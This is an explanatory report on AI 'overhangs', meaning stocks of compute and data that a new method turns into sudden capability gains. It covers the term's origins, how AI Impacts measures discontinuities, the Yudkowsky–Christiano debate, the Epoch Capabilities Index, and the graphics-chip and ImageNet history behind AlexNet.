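# Accumulated Compute and Data Behind Sudden Advances in AI

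## What an overhang is and what it would leave in the record

In artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is an existing stock of computing hardware or data that a new method can immediately turn into much greater capability. Overhangs might explain sudden advances in image recognition (2012), machine translation and the board game Go (around 2016), language models (2019 and 2020), code generation (from 2021), and image generation (2021 and 2022). In each case, a new or revived method used chips or data that had accumulated for other reasons. That accumulation may have made the advance sudden, or it may only have been present at the time.

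### Basic terms

All these advances use neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes numbers (for example, the brightness of each dot in a photograph) through layers of simple arithmetic and produces other numbers that represent an answer, such as "cat". The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by how many it has. Training sets the parameters automatically. A computer feeds the network an example from a collection called the dataset, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

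Compute is the arithmetic needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers. Most of this arithmetic consists of small, independent calculations, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that was designed to draw images and does many simple calculations in parallel. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for scoring and comparing systems. Scores on one benchmark over several years form a trend, and a sudden advance shows up as a score that no one expected from the trend.

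### Origins and senses of the word

The argument about overhangs began with forecasts about the far future. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast that several AI researchers had made in various forms. They expected that processing power beyond that of the human brain would soon be cheap, that software of human ability would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk he and Shulman gave, reports their doubts about the software step. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. They explained that software inventions come one after another. Each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next,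 so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

What happens when human-level AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software was holding it back. If hardware was the limit, the first system will appear as soon as the largest affordable computer can barely run it, leaving no capacity for more copies, and growth will then keep pace with the growth of hardware. If software was the limit, chips will have kept getting cheaper during the search for the missing method, and whoever finds it can immediately run many copies of the system, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg's summary calls this surplus a "hardware overhang". The conclusion was that an early arrival would be gradual and a late one abrupt, and that a late but smooth arrival was hard to argue for coherently.

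The phrase is a little older than the talk. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in *Hard takeoff*, part of a debate with Robin Hanson that LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates to late 2008. Processors of the time took two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky argued that because nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking, getting the theory right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". In the same passage he described a "still subtler" overhang, that people fail to use the experimental data they have already gathered efficiently, so the idea included data from early on.

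*Hardware overhang* (2018), a page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, gives the definition that later writers often start from. An overhang exists if, when somebody develops the software for a powerful AI system, there is already enough hardware to run many such systems. The page also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful system costs a great deal and stays rare.

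These accounts are about running a finished system, which takes far fewer chips than training it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' 2023 blog post *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and needs about eight to run. If those guesses are right, the chips that trained the model could run about 1,250 copies of it. According to a reply on the AI Impacts blog, this use of "overhang" has become less common.

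By 2020 people were also applying the word to training. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, described an overhang as a long period in which people could have built transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) but did not, because no one had realised it was possible. The unused resource in this case is largely money. With the language model GPT-3 in mind, Jones compared the cost of training with the research budgets of the largest technology companies. Jones also considered other possible shortages, including training text, chips and the links between chips.

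Three years later, in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) complained that the term had no agreed meaning, having asked some friends for a definition and received different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so a claim about hardware means nothing unless it specifies the methods. Stein-Perlman suggested defining the term as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One commenter listed seven more uses and suspected there were others.

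Policy debates use "overhang" in yet another way. *Cruxes for overhang* considers a government cap on training compute that is later lifted. Developers might then catch up to where they would have been, or they might only resume progress at the old rate. The post puts the outcome somewhere between the two. In this scenario the method is known all along and a rule limits its use, unlike in 2012 or any of the later cases.

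The sense that fits those cases is closest to the one in LessWrong's *Computing overhang*, which describes new algorithms that exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. From here on, an overhang is a stock of hardware or data that existed before a new method that can turn it into much greater capability at once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) applies the word to both kinds of resource. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text already existed in digital form. The essay compares this with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. It also counts the ability of chip factories to switch to new designs, which is too broad for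 this report because chips that nobody has made yet are not a stock, and obtaining them takes more money and time.

### The conditions

For an advance to count as the release of an overhang in this sense, five things must be true of it.

1. The stock existed before the method, or at least before anybody got the method to work.
2. The stock grew for reasons unconnected with the task, as GPUs did when people bought them to play games.
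3. It lay unused for the task, however busy it was with something else.
4. Enough of it was within reach of an ordinary budget, meaning roughly what groups in the field already spent on a single project.
5. Capability rose quickly once the method appeared, over months or a year or two.

The hardest condition for an overhang to believe is that something useful and easy to obtain lay unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) relies on this condition when it suggests that a human-level AI might improve very fast by reading the whole internet, or because its owners could buy many times more hardware. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, one commenter asks why such a system would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and helpful,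 earlier and less capable systems would have used plenty of it. Another commenter suggests that the right algorithm may be so different from its predecessors that nothing works until suddenly everything does, but concedes that this only shifts what needs explaining. The sudden jump would still need an explanation, which the unused data and hardware cannot provide.

That concession seems right, and it limits what an overhang can explain. A stock can account for the size of a jump but not its date, which depends on why the method was late. One possible reason is that invention is slow and serial. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers another: a research idea often succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day, and a sound idea that does not suit them can look like a failure. Researchers who have seen a method fail on one decade's machines have little reason to try it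 on the next decade's, so the method in an overhang may be an old one that somebody has revived.

Hardware and methods are also hard to separate because each affects the other. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that new software can make larger amounts of hardware usable by splitting the work among many chips. Cheaper hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find new methods sooner. A growing stock of unused hardware therefore tends to bring forward the discovery that puts it to use, and long overhangs should be rarer than they would be if the pace of discovery did not depend on hardware.

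### An invented case

Suppose researchers score programs on how many of 100 birdsong recordings they identify. The best program follows hand-written rules, gets 50 right in year 0, and improves by one a year. Meanwhile, gamers keep the makers of graphics cards in business, and the price of a unit of compute halves every two years, from $320 in year 0 to $10 in year 10. Birdwatching clubs post 1,000 labelled recordings a year for their own pleasure. A typical laboratory spends $4,000 on a project.

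Nobody has yet thought of another method, a neural network that learns from the recordings. With 100 units of compute and 5,000 recordings, it would score 60. Each doubling of compute would add six points, provided the number of recordings grows with the square root of compute. Four times the compute would therefore need twice as many recordings. Jones assumed a rule of this shape for text. The laboratory can first afford 100 units in year 6. How far the method beats the old trend depends on when somebody thinks of it.

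| Year in which the method appears | Compute that $4,000 buys | Recordings available | Score on the old trend | Score with the new method | Gain over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 units | 6,000 | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| 8 | 200 units | 8,000 | 58 | 66 | 8 |
| 10 | 400 units | 10,000 | 60 | 72 | 12 |

If a student discovers the method in year 10, the benchmark score jumps by twelve years' worth of progress at the old rate. In year 6, the same idea would have produced a jump of four years' worth. The extra eight years' worth comes from the stock of compute and data that built up in between, not from any difference in the student's ability.

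The next twelve points take 1,600 units of compute, which $4,000 will buy in year 14, and 20,000 recordings, which the clubs will not have until year 20. A gain that earlier came in a single year now takes ten because the clubs need that long to collect enough recordings.

### What the record should show

An advance that truly came from an overhang should produce a score well above the earlier trend, with the excess most naturally measured in years of progress at the old rate. Other groups should also repeat the result within months and at similar cost once its inventors describe the method, because anyone can buy the chips and the recordings are public. Secrecy could delay this even in a true overhang, so slow copying is evidence against one only where the inventors published enough for others to work from.

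After that, progress should slow as the stock runs out. The commenter who found Bostrom's argument weak said that hardware and content overhangs are one-off events. The birdsong archive is an example, since a program can learn from ten years of recordings at once but then has to wait for new ones. The slowdown need not come soon, because a large stock may take years to absorb. Second Thoughts reported signs of a slowdown in May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT. Demand for AI chips had outgrown supply, rents for four-year-old GPUs were rising instead of falling, and the essay predicted that the shortage would slow progress but not stop it. Rising spending can also hide the end of a stock, because developers who have used up what was already available can pay for more.

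None of these signs belongs to overhangs alone, so it matters what the other explanations predict.

A rival explanation is that nothing sudden happened. Hardware and methods improve all the time, and a public triumph draws attention to many small gains that had already added up. The evidence for steady improvement is good. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study in which Katja Grace compared the two sources of progress over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, an estimate Grace called optimistic because people tend to measure problems where progress is fast. For language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates, with great uncertainty, that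 the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. Over four years that comes to a factor of 81. Anyone who tested systems only at the start and end of those years would mistake steady improvement for a sudden jump. If this explanation is right, a closer search should find intermediate systems with intermediate scores, and the trend after the advance should look much like the trend before it.

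A larger budget can produce a real jump without any idle stock. If the birdsong laboratory had spent $40,000 where everybody else spent $4,000, its score would have stood out, but its rivals could not have matched it on their usual budgets until the price of compute had fallen tenfold. That would take between six and seven years if the price halved every two years. The signs of a larger budget are therefore spending far above the field's norm and slow copying, first by a few rich groups. Progress may also slow afterwards, once spending stops growing, so a slowdown alone does not distinguish a larger budget from an overhang.

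The remaining possibility is a new idea that didn't need the accumulated stock of compute or data. It would also produce a jump, and others could copy it at least as fast as they could in an overhang, since they would need to buy almost nothing. Researchers can check for this by testing the new method with the old resources. If the student's network did nearly as well on a few hundred recordings and the dozen units of compute that $4,000 bought in year 0, the cheap cards and the full archive contributed little to its success.

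By that test, LessWrong's own example of an overhang is doubtful. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. The page treats this as a clear case of new methods making better use of existing machines. But nothing in the figures suggests that the algorithms needed 2003 machines, and if they would have run as well on 1988 machines, they did not draw on accumulated computing power. The figures also don't show a jump. A 43-million-fold gain over fifteen years averages a little more than threefold a year, which is consistent with steady progress.

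## How the size of a jump is measured

Whether an advance was sudden depends on the trend before it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way of making the comparison, which the group worked out between 2015 and 2019 while looking for abrupt progress in the history of technology. A discontinuity, in this sense, is a jump above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years by which the new record came early:

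years ahead of trend = (gain over the last record ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years have passed, the development is 95 years ahead. The same formula gives the twelve-year jump in the birdsong example.

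The formula subtracts the elapsed time, so progress that only catches up with the past trend doesn't count as a jump. If no new record appears for a century and then a century's expected progress arrives at once, the formula gives zero.

To choose the earlier rate, AI Impacts' researchers used their own judgement to decide which stretch of past data formed the current trend. They assumed the trend was a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly followed something else, and took the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch. They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. Some of these jumps came in data so sparse or irregular that no new point could have been very surprising, so the researchers reserved "robust" for clear departures from an established trend.

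### The sums for AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed every year to write the program that labelled them best. A program could make five guesses for each image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The best entry had an error of 28.2 per cent in 2010 and about 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips, reduced the lowest error to 16.4 per cent.

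AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures this jump on three scales: the error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal. It uses several because a percentage point of error is not always equally hard to remove. Going from 50 to 49 per cent is presumably easier than going from 2 to 1 per cent. On the logarithmic scale, equal steps represent equal proportional cuts in error. The reciprocal is the number of images a program labels per mistake.

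| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Earlier yearly rate | Gain in 2012 | Gain ÷ rate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, per cent | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of error | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AlexNet's famous jump was about three, four or six years ahead of trend, depending on the scale, and AI Impacts does not count it as a substantial discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives an error rate of 15.3 per cent for a variant of AlexNet in the contest. Using that figure raises the three results to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years.

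Two problems weaken this verdict. On the raw scale, a program that made no mistakes would have gained 25.8 points and come out 9.75 years ahead, so no result in 2012 could have reached the ten-year mark. The earlier rate also rests on a single interval, from 2010 to 2011, so an ordinary difference between one year's contestants and another's would have turned a modest jump into a substantial one. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.0 per cent, only 1.2 points worse, AlexNet would have been 7.8 years ahead on raw error, 10.5 on the logarithm and 14.2 on the reciprocal.

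Even with a longer record, the measured size of a jump depends on the curve used to represent the past trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. However, the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend.

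### Jumps in the wider history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to the price of books. Twenty of them contained at least one jump that put progress ten years or more ahead of the earlier trend. Ten events produced 14 large and robust discontinuities across 12 of the trends. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

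The 38 trends are not typical, so the share with a large, robust discontinuity, 12 of 38 or 32 per cent, is not a reliable base rate for AI. The researchers asked for examples of abrupt change on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for more, and searched for images of graphs with sudden steps. This gave them about ninety suggestions, and they pursued those with usable data. AI Impacts treats the frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even in this sample, on average only 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, although these jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all the progress.

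The collection includes two AI trends, ImageNet and chess, and neither contains a substantial jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the top program on the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Ratings are in Elo points, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. From 1984 to 2018, the top rating rose in a nearly straight line, with no jump of more than ten years' progress.

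A jump of four years' worth of progress in 2008 stands out because the rest of the record is regular. That year the association moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings also rose sharply on other lists, which did not change their hardware. The Swedish jump was larger than theirs by roughly 120 points, the same amount that the average program on the Swedish list gained. Software and hardware therefore both contributed, but the top rating alone would not have shown how much each did.

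The chess record is much better evidence than the ImageNet one because it covers 34 years. It also shows that steady progress can cause a sensation. Chess machines were improving steadily when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet the press treated the win as a turning point. A machine that improves steadily has to pass the level of the best human players on some particular day.

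Crossing a threshold can create a real jump in the data. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed of carrying a military load over the ocean 351 years ahead of trend. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners averaged only around 1909, but it could not fly the 1,600 or so miles needed. Planes got faster each year, and when their range grew long enough, all those years of improvement entered the transatlantic record at once. The change was abrupt for passengers, even though aircraft engineers had seen speed and range improve steadily. Progress in AI can look sudden in the same way when a system becomes reliable enough to be worth using, even if no stock of hardware or data had been sitting idle.

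Secrecy can similarly make steady progress look sudden. If the public record rises by four points a year while a company that started level with it gains twelve points in equal monthly steps, and the company publishes only at the end of the year, its result will be eight points above the public record. That counts as a discontinuity of two years, because the public record would take two years to rise eight points. AI Impacts' dating rule can have the same effect on old technologies, because it records progress under 2015 if it is known only to have occurred between 2010 and 2015. Conversely, a company can hide a real jump by releasing it in stages.

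### Yudkowsky and Christiano on continuity

Yudkowsky, whose talk of a "discontinuous jolt" helped start the argument about overhangs, has long debated with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano whether the history of technology favours abrupt or continuous progress in AI. Christiano expects continuous progress because of competition. Before anyone can build a machine that does a task very well, someone can usually build one that does it slightly worse, and if the task is valuable, the worse machine is worth building too. On this view, progress may become extremely fast, but each step should follow a slightly less impressive one.

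Yudkowsky replies that some inventions do very little until the last piece is in place. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, either sustains itself or dies out. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains and are only a few times larger, yet humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees made no progress toward it. Yudkowsky also distrusts smooth graphs drawn afterwards. Researchers who look hard enough can often find some quantity that rose steadily through a sudden change, but people at the time may not have known which quantity to watch or what would happen when it reached a given value.

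The size of a jump can depend heavily on the measure used. Nuclear weapons are one of the largest discontinuities AI Impacts found in explosive power per unit of weight, but they do not clearly represent any progress over ordinary explosives in power per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak.

The rest of the collection tends to support Christiano's view where people were trying directly to improve the thing being measured. The sixteen trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six that track something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day, averaged 0.3, and none of those discontinuities were large. Six trends is a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random, but the difference fits Christiano's argument. Designers can push one feature far ahead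 by sacrificing others, whereas rivals are usually already competing to improve what customers pay for.

Christiano's argument is another reason to doubt that cheap hardware and useful data would go unused for long. A confirmed overhang is therefore a case where competition failed to put them to use. For Yudkowsky to be right, such failures must be possible and sometimes large. Neither position establishes how often they happen in AI. Two AI trends with no substantial jump, one of them three years long, are too little evidence to establish it either.

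### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best systems score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, it can no longer be used to tell them apart, so measuring a longer trend requires combining several benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for recent AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded.

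The method adapts item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who took different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. Models rank high if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks rank as hard if capable models do badly on them. Two models can therefore be compared even if they share no benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Epoch AI sets the units by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The estimates do not use release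 dates, so a steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

A benchmark with a steep slope can exaggerate a jump. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best models would go from 20 to 80 per cent in eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML, even though their capability grows at the same rate in both cases.

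Before then the pace was slower, about 6 points a year. The change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first, scored 136.6 on 12 September 2024, against a previous record of 130.0 set twelve weeks earlier. At 6 points a year, it was about ten months ahead of trend. However, that rate comes from a line that includes models released as late as February 2025. The record-setting models from GPT-4, in March 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by only 3 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini was two years ahead. The 3-point rate is itself uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier rate could have been anywhere from zero to 7 points a year.

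The lasting change was in the slope of the trend, which the discontinuity formula captures poorly. Once 14 points a year is the accepted rate, every model that keeps to it scores zero. The ten-year threshold doesn't help either, since meeting it would take a leap of more than 140 points, seven times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a separate test for accelerations that looks for a single date when the pace changed, though Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. The essay *General capability* objects more broadly that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130.

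The newest models are slightly ahead of the 14-point trend. Epoch AI's line, based on record-setting models up to June 2026, reaches 168.0 on 12 November 2026, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. That week Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is six points above the line, or about five months of progress, and just inside the interval. Some of the gap may come from changes to the index, because Epoch AI updates its data from time to time and the line uses scores as of 1 September.

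A record score on the index also does not guarantee a matching gain in usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's top two models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organisation's standard for its employees.

Public scores also lag behind what companies have built. Lifland (2026) pointed out in December, in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model that scored 186.3, when Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. These figures come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds many private benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, it is not directly comparable with the public version. A reader replied to Lifland that the pace of Anthropic's recent releases would have led to about 185 by mid-November. That estimate would put the internal model almost exactly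 on trend, although it was well ahead of anything the public could use.

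## Graphics chips, ImageNet and the AlexNet result of 2012

AlexNet was a neural network of a kind that dates from the 1980s. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games, using more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Gamers' spending had funded the chips, and people had put the photographs on the web for their own purposes, but researchers made the labels to improve image recognition. AlexNet therefore only partly resembles the birdsong example, in which both the cards and the recordings had accumulated for reasons unconnected with the research.

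### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

To draw a scene in a game, a computer has to work out the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second. The steps are much the same for each pixel, and each can be worked out without waiting for the results of its neighbours, so a chip with many small processors can work on many pixels at once.

Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. In a simple layer, each artificial neuron multiplies every number it receives by a parameter and adds up the results. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on another. In mathematical terms, the layer multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix, a rectangular table of parameters. When a batch of examples goes through together, the inputs form a matrix too.

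A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs most programs, has a few powerful cores and uses much of its circuitry to store data and decide which instruction comes next. A graphics chip uses more of its circuitry for arithmetic. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a GTX 280, an Nvidia desktop card with 240 simple cores, while the CPU in the same computer had two. Supplying all those cores with data was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and 99.5 per cent of that time went on moving numbers between the card and the computer's main memory. Raina and colleagues reduced this delay by keeping the parameters on the card and sending the training examples over in large batches.

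Other learning methods suited the hardware less well. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard considered running several on a graphics card, including decision trees and support vector machines, which were then a leading rival to neural networks. They ruled these methods out for reading from memory too often.

### Experiments before AlexNet

Steinkraus and colleagues wanted to speed up handwriting recognition, where training a system could take three weeks. They had seen several attempts to build special machines for the purpose fail because the hardware was expensive, badly documented and soon obsolete. Graphics cards, by contrast, were in every new PC, and a high-end one cost $200 to $500.

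Training a neural network on the graphics card was awkward because the card accepted only short programs called pixel shaders. A shader ran once for each dot in a triangle and could only set that dot's colour values. The researchers therefore stored the network's parameters as pictures and trained it by drawing triangles, using about twenty different shaders. Even adding up a row of numbers took several passes, because the program for one dot could not use the result for another.

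An Nvidia card trained a network with 1,000 neurons in its middle layer 3.3 times as fast as an ordinary CPU program. Intel's optimised mathematics library made the CPU 2.2 times as fast, so the card was then only 1.5 times as fast as the CPU. With only 200 neurons, the CPU was faster. A card from Nvidia's competitor ATI was up to seven times as fast as the ordinary program, but it rounded numbers too coarsely for the network to learn properly.

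A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, got a similar result with convolutional networks, the type that AlexNet belongs to. They rearranged the calculations as matrix multiplications and made training 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a graphics card and 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on a CPU. Graphics cards were already cheap and common, but they had little advantage over a well-programmed CPU for this work.

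That changed as the cards improved and became easier to program. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people write programs for its chips in a language similar to the C programming language. Until then, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), programmers had to translate every problem into graphics operations. Nvidia developed CUDA to make its chips useful for more than graphics, so the computing power did not accumulate entirely by accident. Steinkraus and colleagues had already noticed in 2005 that card makers had a strong incentive to do this, and one of them, Ian Buck, had moved to Nvidia by the time their paper appeared. But CUDA was meant for calculation in general, and the cards were still cheap because of demand from games.

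Much larger speed-ups soon followed. Using CUDA and the GTX 280, Raina and colleagues trained networks 12 to 72 times faster than on a two-core CPU. For a network with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. They could also train a network of about 100 million parameters in around a day instead of several weeks. Comparable networks in papers of the time had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. AlexNet later had only 60 million, but a convolutional network uses each parameter many times per image and so needs more arithmetic for its size.

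Cireşan and colleagues then tested whether the old methods had only lacked computing power. They trained an ordinary network with backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters since the 1980s, and left out the refinements other researchers had added. They used MNIST, a well-known set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and continually distorted the images to create new examples. A graphics card ran the main calculations 40 times faster than a CPU. Their best network took nearly five days to train, which suggests it would have taken about half a year without the card. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record at the time.

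This is good evidence that hardware had limited some old methods. But the previous record was 39 errors, only four more than the new result. MNIST was already too close to solved for extra computing power to produce a visible jump.

In January 2011, the same Swiss laboratory reported in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) that its convolutional networks ran 10 to 60 times faster on graphics cards than on a CPU. The researchers used two GTX 480 cards and two GTX 580s, the model on which AlexNet would later run. They noted that their program became two to three times faster just by moving from a GTX 285 to the next-generation GTX 480. On CIFAR-10, a harder test made up of small colour photographs in ten categories, they reduced the record error from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent.

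*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum in California, reports that a neural network from Schmidhuber's laboratory won four image recognition contests in 2011. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) reports that the network's error rate in one of them, a traffic sign contest, was 0.56 per cent, compared with 1.19 per cent for people, and that the best method without a neural network had about six times the network's error rate. Schmidhuber, who led the laboratory, has an interest in its work being recognised as first, but the contest had independent organisers.

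Before AlexNet, some researchers were already using graphics cards to recognise images and winning competitions with them, but they had not yet trained a network on a dataset comparable to ImageNet. Hsu attributes the limited impact of the 2011 victories to their smaller datasets.

### How researchers made ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who led the project at Stanford, began planning ImageNet in 2006. She wanted pictures for every English noun. Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* explains that programs trained on small datasets tended to overfit, learning the peculiarities of their training pictures and then doing badly on new ones. Li's team hoped a much larger collection would solve this.

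*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built ImageNet. The categories came from WordNet, an existing database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. The team searched for each category's words on several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team added related words ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

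Many of the results were wrong, so the team paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the pictures that contained the object. Several people voted on each picture. The number of votes depended on the category, since people agree more readily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether the cat is Burmese. To set the number, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category. In a later independent check, 99.7 per cent of the labels were correct.

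ImageNet launched in 2009 with over three million labelled pictures and grew to more than 14 million. Its annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The organisers modelled the contest on PASCAL VOC, whose 2010 version had 20 categories. The ImageNet contest had 74 times as many images that year.

The photographs had already accumulated on the web, where people had posted them to share them, sell them or illustrate something, and search engines had indexed them. An earlier dataset suggests that the photographs were not enough without checking. TinyImages, from 2008, contained 80 million pictures, also found by searching for WordNet nouns, but nobody had verified them. Russakovsky and colleagues considered the collection less suitable for testing programs because it had so many errors. It was more than five times as large as ImageNet would become,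 yet no comparable advance followed from it. The lack of checking may not be the only reason, because the pictures were also only 32 pixels square.

Li's team made the ImageNet labels for the task at which AlexNet succeeded, but not with neural networks particularly in mind. The winners of the first two contests used other methods on the same data.

The Toronto group also relied on a second set of purpose-made labels, those of CIFAR-10. For *How Small is Big Enough?*, Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024) interviewed researchers about the dataset and traced it to a 2008 summer school, where graduate students did most of the labelling under Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. One of the two was Alex Krizhevsky, after whom AlexNet is named. CIFAR-10 was small enough for researchers to test designs on an ordinary computer before moving to something larger.

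### How AlexNet worked

In 2011 another of Hinton's students, Ilya Sutskever, persuaded Krizhevsky to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written a CUDA program called cuda-convnet for CIFAR-10, and he now extended it to use more than one card. He spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton later told Hsu, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". The museum and Google published the code in 2025, after five years of negotiation.

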